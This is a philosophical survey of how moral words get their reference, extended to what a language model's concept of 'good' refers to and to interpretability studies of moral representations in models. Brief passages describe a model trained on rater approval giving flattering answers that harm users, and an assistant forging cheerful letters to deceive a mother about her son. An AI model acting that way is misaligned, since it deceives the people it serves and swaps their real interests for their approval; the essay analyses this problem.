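Magnetism requires a reason to think that one moral property is more fundamental than the other candidates. The properties that naturalists usually suggest, such as meeting human needs, are complicated and concern a single species. It is also hard to see why maximizing happiness would be more or less fundamental than respecting duties. A defender could judge what is fundamental by its importance in ethics instead of physics, but would then have to explain why importance in ethics should affect what words refer to. Magnetism also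 implies that everyone could be badly wrong about morality, because the most fundamental candidate might be a property that nobody has ever cared about.

### Deciding and blaming

Ralph Wedgwood, in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), holds that a moral word's role in practical reasoning gives its meaning and determines which property it stands for, if any. The word "and" roughly illustrates how a role can do this. From "A and B" we can infer A and we can infer B, and from A and B separately we can infer "A and B". Only one way of combining the truth of two sentences makes all these inferences valid, so the rules determine what "and" contributes to a sentence.

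Williams reports Wedgwood's first suggestion for "morally wrong", which is that judging an action wrong leads to judging that not doing it is better, all things considered, than doing it. If "morally wrong" refers to the property that makes this step correct, its referent does not depend on which actions a community calls wrong. People on Earth and Moral Twin Earth take the same step, so they refer to the same property and disagree about which actions have it.

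Williams reaches a similar result from radical interpretation, a general theory of what people's thoughts are about. On this theory, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best accounts for how they are disposed to act, given their experiences. The interpretation must do more than make the person's beliefs and desires fit together. David Lewis showed that we could fit someone's behavior just as well by interpreting her as having ordinary opinions about her immediate surroundings but no opinions or concerns about anything further away.

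To rule out such interpretations, Williams adds that the correct interpretation should make the person as responsive as possible to good reasons. Someone who wants a saucer of mud for its own sake may be consistent, but has no good reason to want it. Similarly, if our evidence about emeralds gives us reason to believe that they are all green and no reason to believe that they are all grue, we should interpret people as believing that they are all green.

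Suppose there is good reason to blame people for violating the categorical imperative, but not merely for failing to maximize pleasure. If W stands for violating the categorical imperative, the citizens of Utilitas blame people for something that deserves blame, but they are poor judges of who has done it. If W stands for failing to maximize pleasure, they are good judges of who has done it, but they blame people for something that does not deserve blame. Williams's theory makes W stable only if blaming people for something that does not deserve blame is worse than misjudging who has done something that does. That may be so, but a theory that gave more weight to the accuracy of people's beliefs would favor the interpretation on which W stands for failing to maximize pleasure.

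Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, object to the idea that a word's normative role can fix its referent. They discuss Matti Eklund's version, Referential Normativity, which holds that any two predicates with the same normative role must have the same referent. Eklund thinks anyone who believes that reality itself favors some ways of acting over others needs this principle. If our "right" and another community's "right" could refer to different properties, such a person would want to know which community's word matches what reality favors. But asking which actions are really right would not help, because in our language "right" refers to our property. Eklund does not commit to the principle, but if it is true, even humans and intelligent spiders could disagree about what is right.

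Schroeter and Schroeter think the role contains too little information to pick out one exact property, which would have to settle whether every possible action is right. The role consists of connections with motivation, emotion and action. They argue that an interpretation of people's words should help explain how those people reason. For example, Theresa May's beliefs and desires explain why, as British prime minister, she submitted her Brexit plan to Parliament for the third time. They could not explain this if we interpreted her word "Brexit" as referring to the number three. An interpretation of "right" that ignores how people classify actions seems to have a similar fault.

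Eklund suggests that normative words might refer in a different way from other words. Schroeter and Schroeter answer that we would still need to know why these words refer to a property instead of merely expressing an attitude. Their objection counts more against Referential Normativity on its own than against Williams's account, because Williams applies the same principle to "green" and to "wrong". But he can get from a role to one particular property only by assuming facts about what people have reason to do.

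### Rubin's trilemma

A naturalist who relies on such facts has to say what they are. Rubin (2015), in *Normatively Enriched Moral Meta‐Semantics*, makes this demand of David Brink and Mark van Roojen, who defend naturalist realism against Moral Twin Earth. On their theories, what moral words refer to depends at least partly on normative facts that are not themselves moral, such as facts about what is rational. If these facts are the same on both planets, the words can have the same referent even though people use them differently. Rubin argues that every account of these facts causes trouble:

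1. If they cannot be reduced to natural facts, naturalism is false.
2. If they reduce to people's actual or hypothetical attitudes, moral facts depend on those attitudes, and moral realism is false.
3. If they reduce to natural facts that do not depend on attitudes, another Twin Earth argument applies to them.

To illustrate the third point, suppose that being rational is the natural property of doing what best meets one's needs. We can imagine a planet where the word "rational" plays the same role as ours but refers to a different property. If we would still seem to disagree with its people about what is rational, the original problem arises again for "rational".

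Some naturalists won't mind the second result, and Railton already accepts something like it for a person's good. But naturalists who want "right" to keep one referent have another reason to avoid it. If reasons depend on what people would want when fully informed, and that differs between the two planets, then "right" may again refer to a different property on each planet.

*Good on Twin Earth* makes the related proposal that moral words behave much like words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "gold", but refer to moral kinds. The two peoples can therefore disagree about what belongs to these kinds, and current usage does not settle how to define them. This explains why a correct definition of "good" would be a discovery. But if we need moral theory to say what makes something a moral kind, a naturalist still has to explain what makes that theory correct, and so faces Rubin's choices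 again.

### Analytic naturalism

Analytic naturalists such as Jackson define moral words by their roles in folk morality. Elliott and Isserow explain that a property can fill a role without fitting it perfectly. "Right" refers to the property that best fits the word's role, provided the fit is close enough. Folk morality can therefore be wrong about which actions are right, just as folk physics is wrong to treat weight and mass as the same thing.

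This gives moral words some stability, because the same property may come closest to fitting the folk moralities of both planets if those moralities differ only a little. If they differ more, different properties may fit best, and analytic naturalism then implies that "right" has two referents. Elliott and Isserow accept this implication because they think Sonya and Kano can still disagree about reasons.

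They think the disagreement would survive even if "reason" also had two referents. We would recognize Kano's words as normative only if his theory connected them to nonnormative facts, such as how people behave, in much the way ours does. If the two theories make similar connections but apply the words to different actions, they are likely to make incompatible claims about the world, and Sonya and Kano would disagree about those claims.

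The claims might be compatible. Our theory might include the claim that people usually do what they believe they have most reason to do, and Kano's might include the same claim about "reason" in his sense. Ours could be true of people on Earth and his of people on his planet. They would conflict only if each were about everyone.

Elliott and Isserow have a better answer to the charge that their view is chauvinistic. Horgan and Timmons argue that if our folk morality defines our moral concepts, people with a different folk morality cannot have those concepts, or even understand us. But according to analytic naturalism, understanding folk morality means understanding how certain properties relate to each other and to the nonmoral world. Someone who understands these relations can imagine them being different. Sonya could therefore learn Kano's theory and even state it in her own language. Disagreeing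 with the folk morality of her own planet requires the same ability.

### What one ought and what one twin-ought to do

All these theories try to explain what moral words refer to, or how people can disagree when they use them. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, argues that even a complete answer would leave open the practical problem of what to do. He is responding to a 2025 book by Timothy Williamson, who holds that moral language often expresses truths that do not depend on our minds, and that we know many of them. Sharon Street had objected to Boyd's kind of realism that another community's "good" could refer to a different property, and that nothing beyond people's attitudes would settle whose sense is better. Williamson replied that both communities could still be stating truths independent of their minds. Clarke-Doane agrees, but thinks the practical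 problem is the real difficulty.

Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. A different property guides people on Moral Twin Earth the way "ought" guides us, and by that standard we "twin-ought" not to kill him. Like the fully informed visitor to Moral Twin Earth, we would still have to decide which standard to follow. Saying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help, because we also twin-ought to do what we twin-ought to do.

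Clarke-Doane compares this problem with Moore's open question. Moore asked whether something with a given natural property is good, whereas Clarke-Doane asks what to do given that it is good. He says the problem would remain even if reference magnetism gave everyone's "ought" the same referent, because learning what a word refers to does not settle whether to kill someone.

He considers four replies on Williamson's behalf:

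- Someone can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it. Clarke-Doane replies that he is asking about deliberation, not motivation.
- The property we call "ought" may be more natural than its twin. He repeats an example from Eklund, in which one community's word "tasty" picks out a more fundamental property because the food its people like contains a certain chemical element. This would not show that they have better taste. If "natural" is itself a normative word, we can ask whether to follow what is natural or what is "twin-natural".
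- There may be no twin properties at all. Then we would still have to decide whether to be guided by the normative properties that do exist. Clarke-Doane quotes Simon Blackburn: "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it".
- Knowing what we ought to do may simply be what it is to settle what to do. If that is a factual claim about "settling", he says, there is also a relation of "twin-settling", and we have to choose between them. If it expresses a commitment to act, then something other than knowledge of a fact has settled the matter.

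The last reply is the most promising. A realist can say that once we know what we ought to do, there is nothing more to find out, only a choice to make. Clarke-Doane accepts much of this, since he himself concludes that normative facts do not make our choices for us. He thinks the only people who avoid the problem are some noncognitivists, who hold that judging what one ought to do is basically deciding what to do, and a decision ends in an intention. We cannot both kill the man and spare him, so an intention settles the question in a way that a further fact does not.

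Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need normative knowledge to make decisions. A person who sees a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and that she can help, but not that helping would be good.

A role theory such as Wedgwood's offers a partial answer. If a visitor to Moral Twin Earth began using "twin-ought" to settle all her decisions, the theory would imply that her word now referred to what she ought to do, and that she was often mistaken about what that was. But she could give the twin property a neutral name and keep choosing actions that have it, and the theory's account of what her words refer to would give her no reason to stop.

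### Which referents depend on idealized endorsement

The pill that makes everyone approve of murder gives a way to compare these theories. Suppose a community has always had the dispositions that the pill produces, and that idealizing its members would not change them. Its word "right" plays the same role as ours. Whether the word could then refer to a property that murders have depends on what fixes its referent:

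| Theory | Does the referent depend on what the speakers would endorse if idealized? |
|---|---|
| Boyd's theory with epistemic access | Partly, because it depends on what their unbiased reasoning would track |
| Reference magnetism | No, if rightness is fundamental enough to outweigh differences in use |
| Wedgwood's and Williams's role theories | No, unless facts about what is better or blameworthy depend on idealized attitudes |
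| Brink's and van Roojen's theories | Only if the normative facts they use reduce to idealized attitudes |
| Analytic naturalism based on present folk morality | Not directly, but it depends on the moral theory they now accept |
| Analytic naturalism based on mature folk morality | Yes, because it depends on the theory they would accept after debate and reflection |

On Boyd's theory, the community's word "right" could refer to a property that murders have, if their reasoning gave them increasingly accurate beliefs about that property. Their approval alone does not make murder right in their sense of the word. Reference magnetism and the role theories can avoid the result that "right" refers to such a property only if there is a sufficiently fundamental property of rightness, or if there are facts about reasons and value that do not depend on what idealized people would want.

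## What fixes the reference of a network's concept

Suppose a company trained a language model on millions of pages written by the community whose members have always approved of murder. The referent of the model's word "good" would depend partly on the referent of the community's word, which theories such as Boyd's and Wedgwood's differ on. It would also depend on how a network's words and internal states come to refer to anything. They might get their referents from the people who wrote the training data, or from what training rewarded. Some philosophers think a model's words have no referents.

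### What the training data leave open

In a simple case, designers show a network descriptions of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ, each with a label yᵢ that gives its goodness as a number. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total error

Σᵢ ℓ(c(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where c(x) is the score the network gives to outcome x, and ℓ measures how far a score is from its label. Suppose that in every example, idealized people endorse the outcome exactly to the degree that it has F, the property behind their endorsement. A network that computes endorsement and a network that computes F then have the same total error. More examples of this kind would not help. Which function the network ends up computing would depend on other things, such as which one its architecture makes easier to learn.

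Text can reveal more than labels can, because writers discuss cases that never happened. People write that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. A network that had learned the flexible reading, on which the people in each outcome judge that outcome, would predict such sentences badly. But the sentences fit both the rigidified reading and the property reading, since the idealized selves of actual people would condemn slavery even in a world that approved of it. To separate those two readings, the data would have to include judgments about what is right if our own dispositions turn out to have been different all along. Few people write about that case, and they disagree about it.

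People's actual approval may fit the training data better than either idealized endorsement or F. Nobody who labeled the examples or wrote the text was fully informed. Wherever ignorance affected their judgments, a network that tracks actual approval will have lower error than one that tracks either alternative.

A complete list of the network's scores would not settle what its concept refers to, because representations can be wrong. Suppose the network gives a high score to m, the outcome in which everyone has taken the pill and murder is common. That score is correct if the concept stands for what the people in each outcome would endorse, but if it stands for F, the score is a mistake, like taking a mirage for water.

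Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, raise this problem with an imaginary credit-scoring network called SmartCredit. Programmers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores that human credit assessors had given. It gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. The bank says the number represents how creditworthy she is, and Lucie asks what makes it mean that. The training history fits the bank's answer equally as well as it fits the view that 550 represents the score a human assessor would have given her. If the assessors were prejudiced against some neighborhoods, a low score for a reliable applicant from one of those neighborhoods would be wrong as a measure of creditworthiness but right as a prediction of an assessor's score.

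### The word and the representation behind it

The word "good" in a model's output and the internal representation that guides its choices might both refer to goodness, but they need not refer to the same thing. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) distinguishes theories of how mental states get their meaning from theories of how words do. He argues that language models are not plausible sources of mental content, but that their words can still be meaningful because words depend on a language that already exists. In Gareth Evans's account of names, one of the theories he uses, only some speakers, called producers, can sustain the practice of using a name, while others just use it. On this account, a model can use names meaningfully but cannot be a producer.

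Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's moral advice is true needs a theory of what its words refer to. If the model is an agent, a theory of what its internal representation refers to matters more, because the model uses that representation to select actions whether or not it describes them. A model could write "this plan is good", and the sentence could be true, even though the representation it used to select the plan stood for the user's approval.

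### Inheriting reference from human writers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply Kripke's and Putnam's ideas to a model's words. They describe ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student, Luke, who first learns of the mathematician Peano from that sentence in a very short article and texts it to a friend. The ants' tracks do not refer to anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano. As in Kripke's example of Gödel and Schmidt, the history of the name, rather than Luke's beliefs, determines whom he is talking about.

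A model trained on the same article receives a name with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that having contact only with text does not prevent a model's words from referring. They compare the model to an imagined person, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. Most people would presumably say that Izzy can refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that a model's words do refer, since that depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community.

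If a model inherits the word "good" in this way, the word refers to whatever it refers to when people use it. Whether that is idealized endorsement or F then depends on human language, not on how the model works internally. Even if a model predicted every use of "good" by calculating what informed people would approve of, its word could still refer to F, just as Luke's "Peano" does not refer to the person who fits his belief.

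If a model were trained on a twin community's text, its word "good" would refer to the same property as the community's. If causal regulation fixes reference, that is the property that regulates the community's use of the word, so models from the two planets could give opposite answers about the trolley and both be right. If "good" refers to the same property for everyone who uses it to make decisions and assign blame, at least one of those models is mistaken.

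Real training data come from many communities. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge in a footnote that this might make a model's reference highly indeterminate, though they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale. If half the training text came from Earth and half from Moral Twin Earth, and "right" referred to a different property on each planet, the model would have no single referent to inherit.

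### Whether inheriting reference needs an intention

Kripke says that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that reference requires at most an implicit intention, like a child's, to follow the community's usage. They leave open whether language models can have such an intention.

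Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model doesn't need the intention because its design serves the same purpose. The intention ensures that a speaker continues an existing practice, and engineers build language models to apply words as the training texts do. Koch applies this argument to proper names and to "paradigm terms", a wider class that includes words for kinds of things. Whether it extends to "good" depends on whether "good" works like a word for a kind, as Boyd thinks and Parfit denies.

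In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), Mitchell Green objects that models do not learn or use words as people do. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that the mechanism can be quite different, as long as engineers design the model to continue our practices. This is a good answer to Green. It also means that, despite the gap in the training data, the model's word "good" refers to the same thing as the word used by the people who wrote the data, even if nothing they wrote reveals what that is.

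Further training on human approval might change what the model's word "good" refers to. On Koch's account, the word keeps its referent as long as developers are still trying to make the model use language as people do. If they rewarded the model for calling things good whenever its raters liked them, they would be giving the word a new use, as in the aardvark example.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that the model's outputs can have meaning and truth-value. As the subtitle indicates, it appeals to design intention and derivative reference. If designers' intentions fix what a model's words refer to, the referent of its "good" may depend on what its developers meant the word to stand for.

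Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the view that an intention is needed to fix what a word means. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that, but what she said still seems false. Her own intention therefore helped determine what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow such intentions to be implicit, so a speaker need not be able to describe them.

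They argue that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. Training only teaches a model to predict tokens, which are normally pieces of text, and the same kind of network could process tokens that stood for amino acids or a fish's brain activity. On their view, "good" in a model's output refers to neither idealized endorsement nor F, whatever text or feedback the model learned from. Readers give the output a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

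Part of their evidence is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the vector the network starts with. As Grindrod explains, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, replaces each word's initial vector with one that depends on the surrounding words. The network can represent "bank" differently in a text about rivers and a text about money. This removes one reason to deny that the model has intentions, though it doesn't show that the model has them.

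Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. They think a model trained on English\* would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights (the numbers that determine how it processes text) as one trained on English, if the training data were otherwise the same. They use this to argue against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that a model's words get their meaning partly because the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

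Someone who accepts Putnam's verdict on Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ can accept this example too. But if two models with the same weights can refer to different things, we cannot learn what either one refers to by inspecting its weights.

Moral Twin Earth differs from English\* because its people write different things about trolleys than we do, so a model trained on their text would have different weights. A closer moral counterpart to English\* would be a community whose praise responds to a property other than F, even though the two properties coincide in every case anyone there has written about.

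### What training selected the representation for

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies theories on which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and if evolution or learning favored the state for carrying that information. This history explains how a representation can be wrong. For example, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favored them for doing so, and a cell that fires when there is no edge therefore misrepresents the scene.

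They argue that a model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they learned about it from others. The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task within language. They think that reinforcement learning from human feedback can provide a function that involves the world. This training has several steps:

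1. The model produces several outputs for each of many prompts.
2. Human workers rank the outputs by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness.
3. Developers train another network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any output.
4. They adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training a model with a reward gives it the function of producing true statements, because the reward depends partly on whether the model's outputs match reality.

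The argument is less convincing for goodness. Suppose raters usually approve of good answers but sometimes approve of flattering ones that harm the user. In those cases, an internal state that tracks approval earns more reward than one that tracks F, so training favors it. In this kind of training, approval plays the part that danger plays for Millikan's beavers, because scoring an answer highly is useful to the network only when the raters would approve of it.

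The same worry applies to truthfulness, because raters reward what they believe to be true. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a representation can be unreliable, as when prey animals often react to predators that are not there. But those reactions were useful because predators were sometimes there, whereas a false answer that a rater believes gets as much reward as a true one. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking the facts directly, for example by running a program the model has written, but they have no comparable test for goodness.

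Idealized endorsement is an even less likely referent on this theory. No fully informed person ranked any of the outputs, so the reward never depended on what such a person would say. Sinclair similarly objected to Railton that ideal circumstances that never occur cannot explain real events. So if function fixes reference, the best candidate is the raters' actual approval. F is a serious candidate only if success in training depended on F itself.

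Training on text alone gives a less definite result. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in a later blog post that predicting text may sometimes be enough, especially in formally constrained domains. For example, a network that predicts legal moves in a board game may track the positions of the pieces because this helps it predict the next move. If moral text works the same way, the network will track whatever helps it predict what people write, and people's attitudes influence what they write more directly than F does.

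These theories can assign different referents to the word and the representation in the same network:

| How developers trained the network | The word "good", if it inherits its referent | The representation that guides choices, if its function decides |
|---|---|---|
| On our text | What our word refers to | Probably what we call good |
| On a twin community's text | What their word refers to | Probably what they call good |
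| On our text, then on our raters' approval | What our word refers to, unless training gave it a new use | What our raters approve of |
| On a twin community's text, then on our raters' approval | What their word refers to, unless training gave it a new use | What our raters approve of |

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to extending function-based theories to language models. The theories became credible as accounts of animals without language, which evolution selected for functions such as feeding and fleeing. Developers select a language model for producing adequate language, and its connection with the world comes from its human raters. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly warns that inheriting a causal link to human language might not be enough for reference if the model has no function that involves the world. Cojocariu's objection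 is a serious problem for the claim that the network represents F, but less of one for the claim that it represents the raters' approval, because the raters' judgments directly shaped its training.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, set aside the question of what words refer to. They treat fairness as a social object, whose concept consists of everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness. They argue that a language model already grasps such concepts because it learns from what society has written. But if the model's concept of goodness consists only of these connections, the theory can't be used to determine whether the model is wrong about goodness when society is wrong about it.

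The role theories of Wedgwood and Williams suggest that a representation could refer to goodness even after training on approval. If it settles what the network does in the way that judgments about what is better settle what people do, it might stand for what is better, even when the network mostly applies it to things that raters like. The network's judgments about goodness would then be badly mistaken, and a twin-trained network's representation would refer to the same property as ours.

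Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a problem for such theories using the word "and". An AND gate is an electronic circuit that gives an output only when both of its inputs are on, which matches how "and" works in logic. But an electrical panel with an AND gate does not have the concept of conjunction. Similarly, a thermostat has a state that determines what it does, and nobody thinks this state refers to what is better. A defender of a role theory has to say what more is needed and whether the network has it.

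### Contents foreign to human language

So far the candidates have been things that people can describe. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that an AI could have contents that no human language can express, and that something quite unlike a human linguistic practice could fix those contents. They point out that our names refer through causal chains partly because we care where a name came from and let experts correct us. If we had behaved otherwise, a different theory of reference would have been true of us.

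In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical, weather, traffic and other data and finds a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. This factor may not fit any of our categories. A network's concept of "good" could similarly stand for a feature that is shared by the outcomes people praise but differs from both endorsement and F in unfamiliar cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept, in their blog post, that the contents of language models may be partly or fully alien.

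On this view, a twin community's text or its raters' approval could also produce a concept for which that community has no word. Cappelen and Dever made an earlier and more definite proposal, that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so a model's representation of the name may have no dominant source. "Good" raises a further difficulty. If F causes people's approval and their approval causes what they write, Cappelen and Dever have to specify which part of this causal chain "good" refers to.

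Even if an AI can have alien contents, we can't assign it contents arbitrarily. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying it's snowing because of where its quartz crystals are. This is unconvincing because the position of the crystals couldn't explain why the rock says one thing and not another. A better account would start with what contents are for. For example, it makes sense for causal chains to fix what names refer to, because we use names to pass on information about things we know only imperfectly. Similarly, the right account of the contents of an AI that guides the economy should help us assess how well it does that.

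This approach doesn't settle whether an outcome-ranking AI's concept of goodness refers to endorsement or to F until we say what standard the AI has to meet. Developers who want to meet people's needs would treat a popular but harmful plan as a failure, but a company that wants satisfied customers might not.

Cappelen and Dever also distinguish two ways for us to adopt an AI's word, such as "gloobish", which they call semantic and metasemantic deference. In semantic deference, we define the word by what the AI does, so that calling something gloobish means that it has whichever feature the AI signals with a red light. In metasemantic deference, we let the AI fix the word's referent, so that the word simply stands for the feature, whatever that is. This matches Kripke's distinction between giving a word's meaning and fixing its referent.

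The same distinction applies when an AI takes its concept of goodness from us. If the concept means "what people call good", it applies to murder in a world where the pill has led people to call murder good. If our use of the word only fixed the concept's referent, the concept still refers, even in that world, to whatever property we were picking out. Training on present usage would look the same in either case.

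Cappelen and Dever apply their view to an imaginary law that forbids AI systems to injure humans or let them come to harm. An AI can follow this law exactly only if it shares our concept of harm. If its concept is different, they suggest checking whether facts about human flourishing determine what that concept refers to. In a network trained on approval, facts about ratings may have done more than facts about flourishing to determine what the concept refers to, which gives its developers a reason to worry.

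### The pointers problem

A designer might hope to avoid these questions by telling an AI to bring about whatever its concept of goodness applies to. This does not work, for a reason that already arises when an AI tries to help a single person. In a standard model of decision-making, a person chooses the action a that maximizes

E[u(Z) | a],

the expected value of u(Z) given that action. Here Z stands for the features of the world she cares about, as she understands them, and u says how much she values each way they could turn out. She cannot observe most of these features directly. Suppose she wants her son, who moved abroad and lost touch, to be happy. An assistant could forge cheerful letters from him, which would raise her estimate of his happiness without giving her what she wants.

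To help her, the assistant has to know what her idea of her son's happiness corresponds to in the world. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call this the pointers problem, which is to find out what in the world, if anything, the variables in someone's model stand for. Sometimes a variable stands for nothing, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. It is easier to find what "tree" refers to, because trees form a repeating pattern that almost any observer would find useful. "Good" may be harder, because idealized endorsement and F could both fit everything the person has said.

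An AI whose objective is to maximize the score c(x) has the same problem with its own concept. If all that matters is the number the network computes from a description of an outcome, a false description with a high score is as good as a real improvement. Designers who want real improvements have to treat the score as an estimate of something outside the network, and they have to choose a referent to say what it estimates. If the score estimates idealized endorsement, the AI should revise it when it learns more about what informed people would approve of. If it estimates F, and F is the meeting of human needs, the AI should revise it when it learns more about whether those needs are met.

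It matters what we say a network's concept refers to, even though reference is not a further cause of what the network does beyond its weights and inputs. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for networks should explain how errors are possible and help predict what happens when we intervene on an internal state. If a network consistently changed its scores in response to evidence about approval and ignored evidence about needs, we would have a reason to say its concept stood for endorsement. If it had no consistent way of correcting its scores, there might be no fact about whether the concept referred to endorsement or to the property behind it, and further training could push it either way.

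## Whether current models distinguish the good from the approved

To find out whether a network's concept of goodness refers to endorsement or to the property behind it, researchers would have to vary evidence about approval independently of evidence about people's needs. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 have not done this, but they have located moral representations inside language models, compared models' verdicts with people's, and distinguished a model's representation of what is true from its representation of what someone believes. Most used open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect, so the results may not hold for stronger proprietary models.

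### What a linear probe can find

When a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. For a hidden state h, it computes

w · h + b,

where training on labeled examples sets the numbers in w and b. The probe puts the sentence in one class if the result is above zero and in the other if it is below. The list w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and sentences that lie further along it get higher scores. If the probe also works on new sentences, the hidden states contain information that separates the two classes.

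Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained such probes on three models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The probes were meant to detect care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the six kinds of moral concern in a psychological theory called Moral Foundations Theory. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence raised the concern and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, although the test sets contained only 8 to 16 sentences.

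The six directions also partly overlapped, with an average cosine of 0.26 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For six non-moral concepts, such as tense and number, the average was 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part might be emotional charge, since moral sentences also tend to be emotional.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues found moral directions in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find each direction, they averaged the hidden states for scenarios about one moral foundation and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, such as breaches of etiquette. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled. In the seven base models, which developers had trained only to predict text, the directions separated the posts for all five foundations tested, though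 sometimes only slightly. These models therefore had moral directions before anyone trained them on human approval. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction to the hidden state also changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the amount added.

This shows that models represent moral content and that the representation can affect their answers, but not whether a direction tracks approval or goodness. People wrote or labeled the examples, and nearly everything in them that people approve of is also good by ordinary standards. A probe's accuracy therefore cannot show which of the two the direction tracks, just as a network's error on its training data could not.

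A direction may track a sentence's topic rather than a verdict. Comforting a child and hitting one both concern care, so a direction that picks out sentences about care could give both a high score. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested for this in 23 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. They used 251,334 crowd judgments to score everyday actions on ten categories, including care and harm, and averaged each model's hidden states for the clearest examples of each category. If a model represented care and harm as opposites, the two averages would have a negative cosine. The cosine was positive in 18 of the 23 models. Sanctity and degradation were the only such pair with a negative cosine in every model.

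Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict all ten scores, and it accounted for at most 26% of their variation. Within a category, the correlation between how typical an action was for people and how close it lay to the model's average never exceeded 0.55. These poor matches with the crowd's approval are not evidence that the model tracks goodness instead, because the model may represent approval poorly or in a form that a linear probe misses. The positive cosines could also come from some other direction that separates kindness from cruelty.

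Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the verdict. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version was better than the other, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, and others in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the study's purpose checked the pairs, and 227 remained. The researchers then studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each of 14 models, they copied the output of these heads from one version to the other and measured how much the answer changed.

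The ten heads identified as moral in each model were just as important for the other norms. The heads' share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Without that word, their share was also the same for phrases about something good or bad happening to a person, where nobody's conduct was in question. So the models seem to have a general mechanism for distinguishing better from worse, which is a more promising place to look for a concept of goodness than a direction for moral topics. But people approve of good fortune as well as benefiting from it, so these phrases do not separate endorsement from the property behind it either.

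### Agreement with people's verdicts

Base models can reproduce many human moral judgments without seeing any human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had four base models label moral claims as true or false. An algorithm searched for a set of labels with no contradictions, in which the model could predict each label from the rest. On 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank collection, the labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time. On everyday moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, one model's accuracy rose from 67% to 96%.

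Predicting text evidently teaches a model a lot about what people consider right. However, Norm Bank is meant to record what participants thought, not to set a standard for what is right. A network that tracked goodness better than the participants did would therefore lose points on it for disagreeing with them.

Alizadeh and colleagues also compared statements that a group of people has a certain right with statements that the group should have it. The models made fewer errors on the "should" statements, so they respond to the difference between how people are treated and how they ought to be treated. But a network could do this whether "ought" tracked endorsement or the property behind it.

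Models agree with people less when people disagree with each other. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments of them from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. When nearly all the people agreed, so did the models. When people split about evenly, the GPT models' share differed from theirs by 34 percentage points on average, and the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

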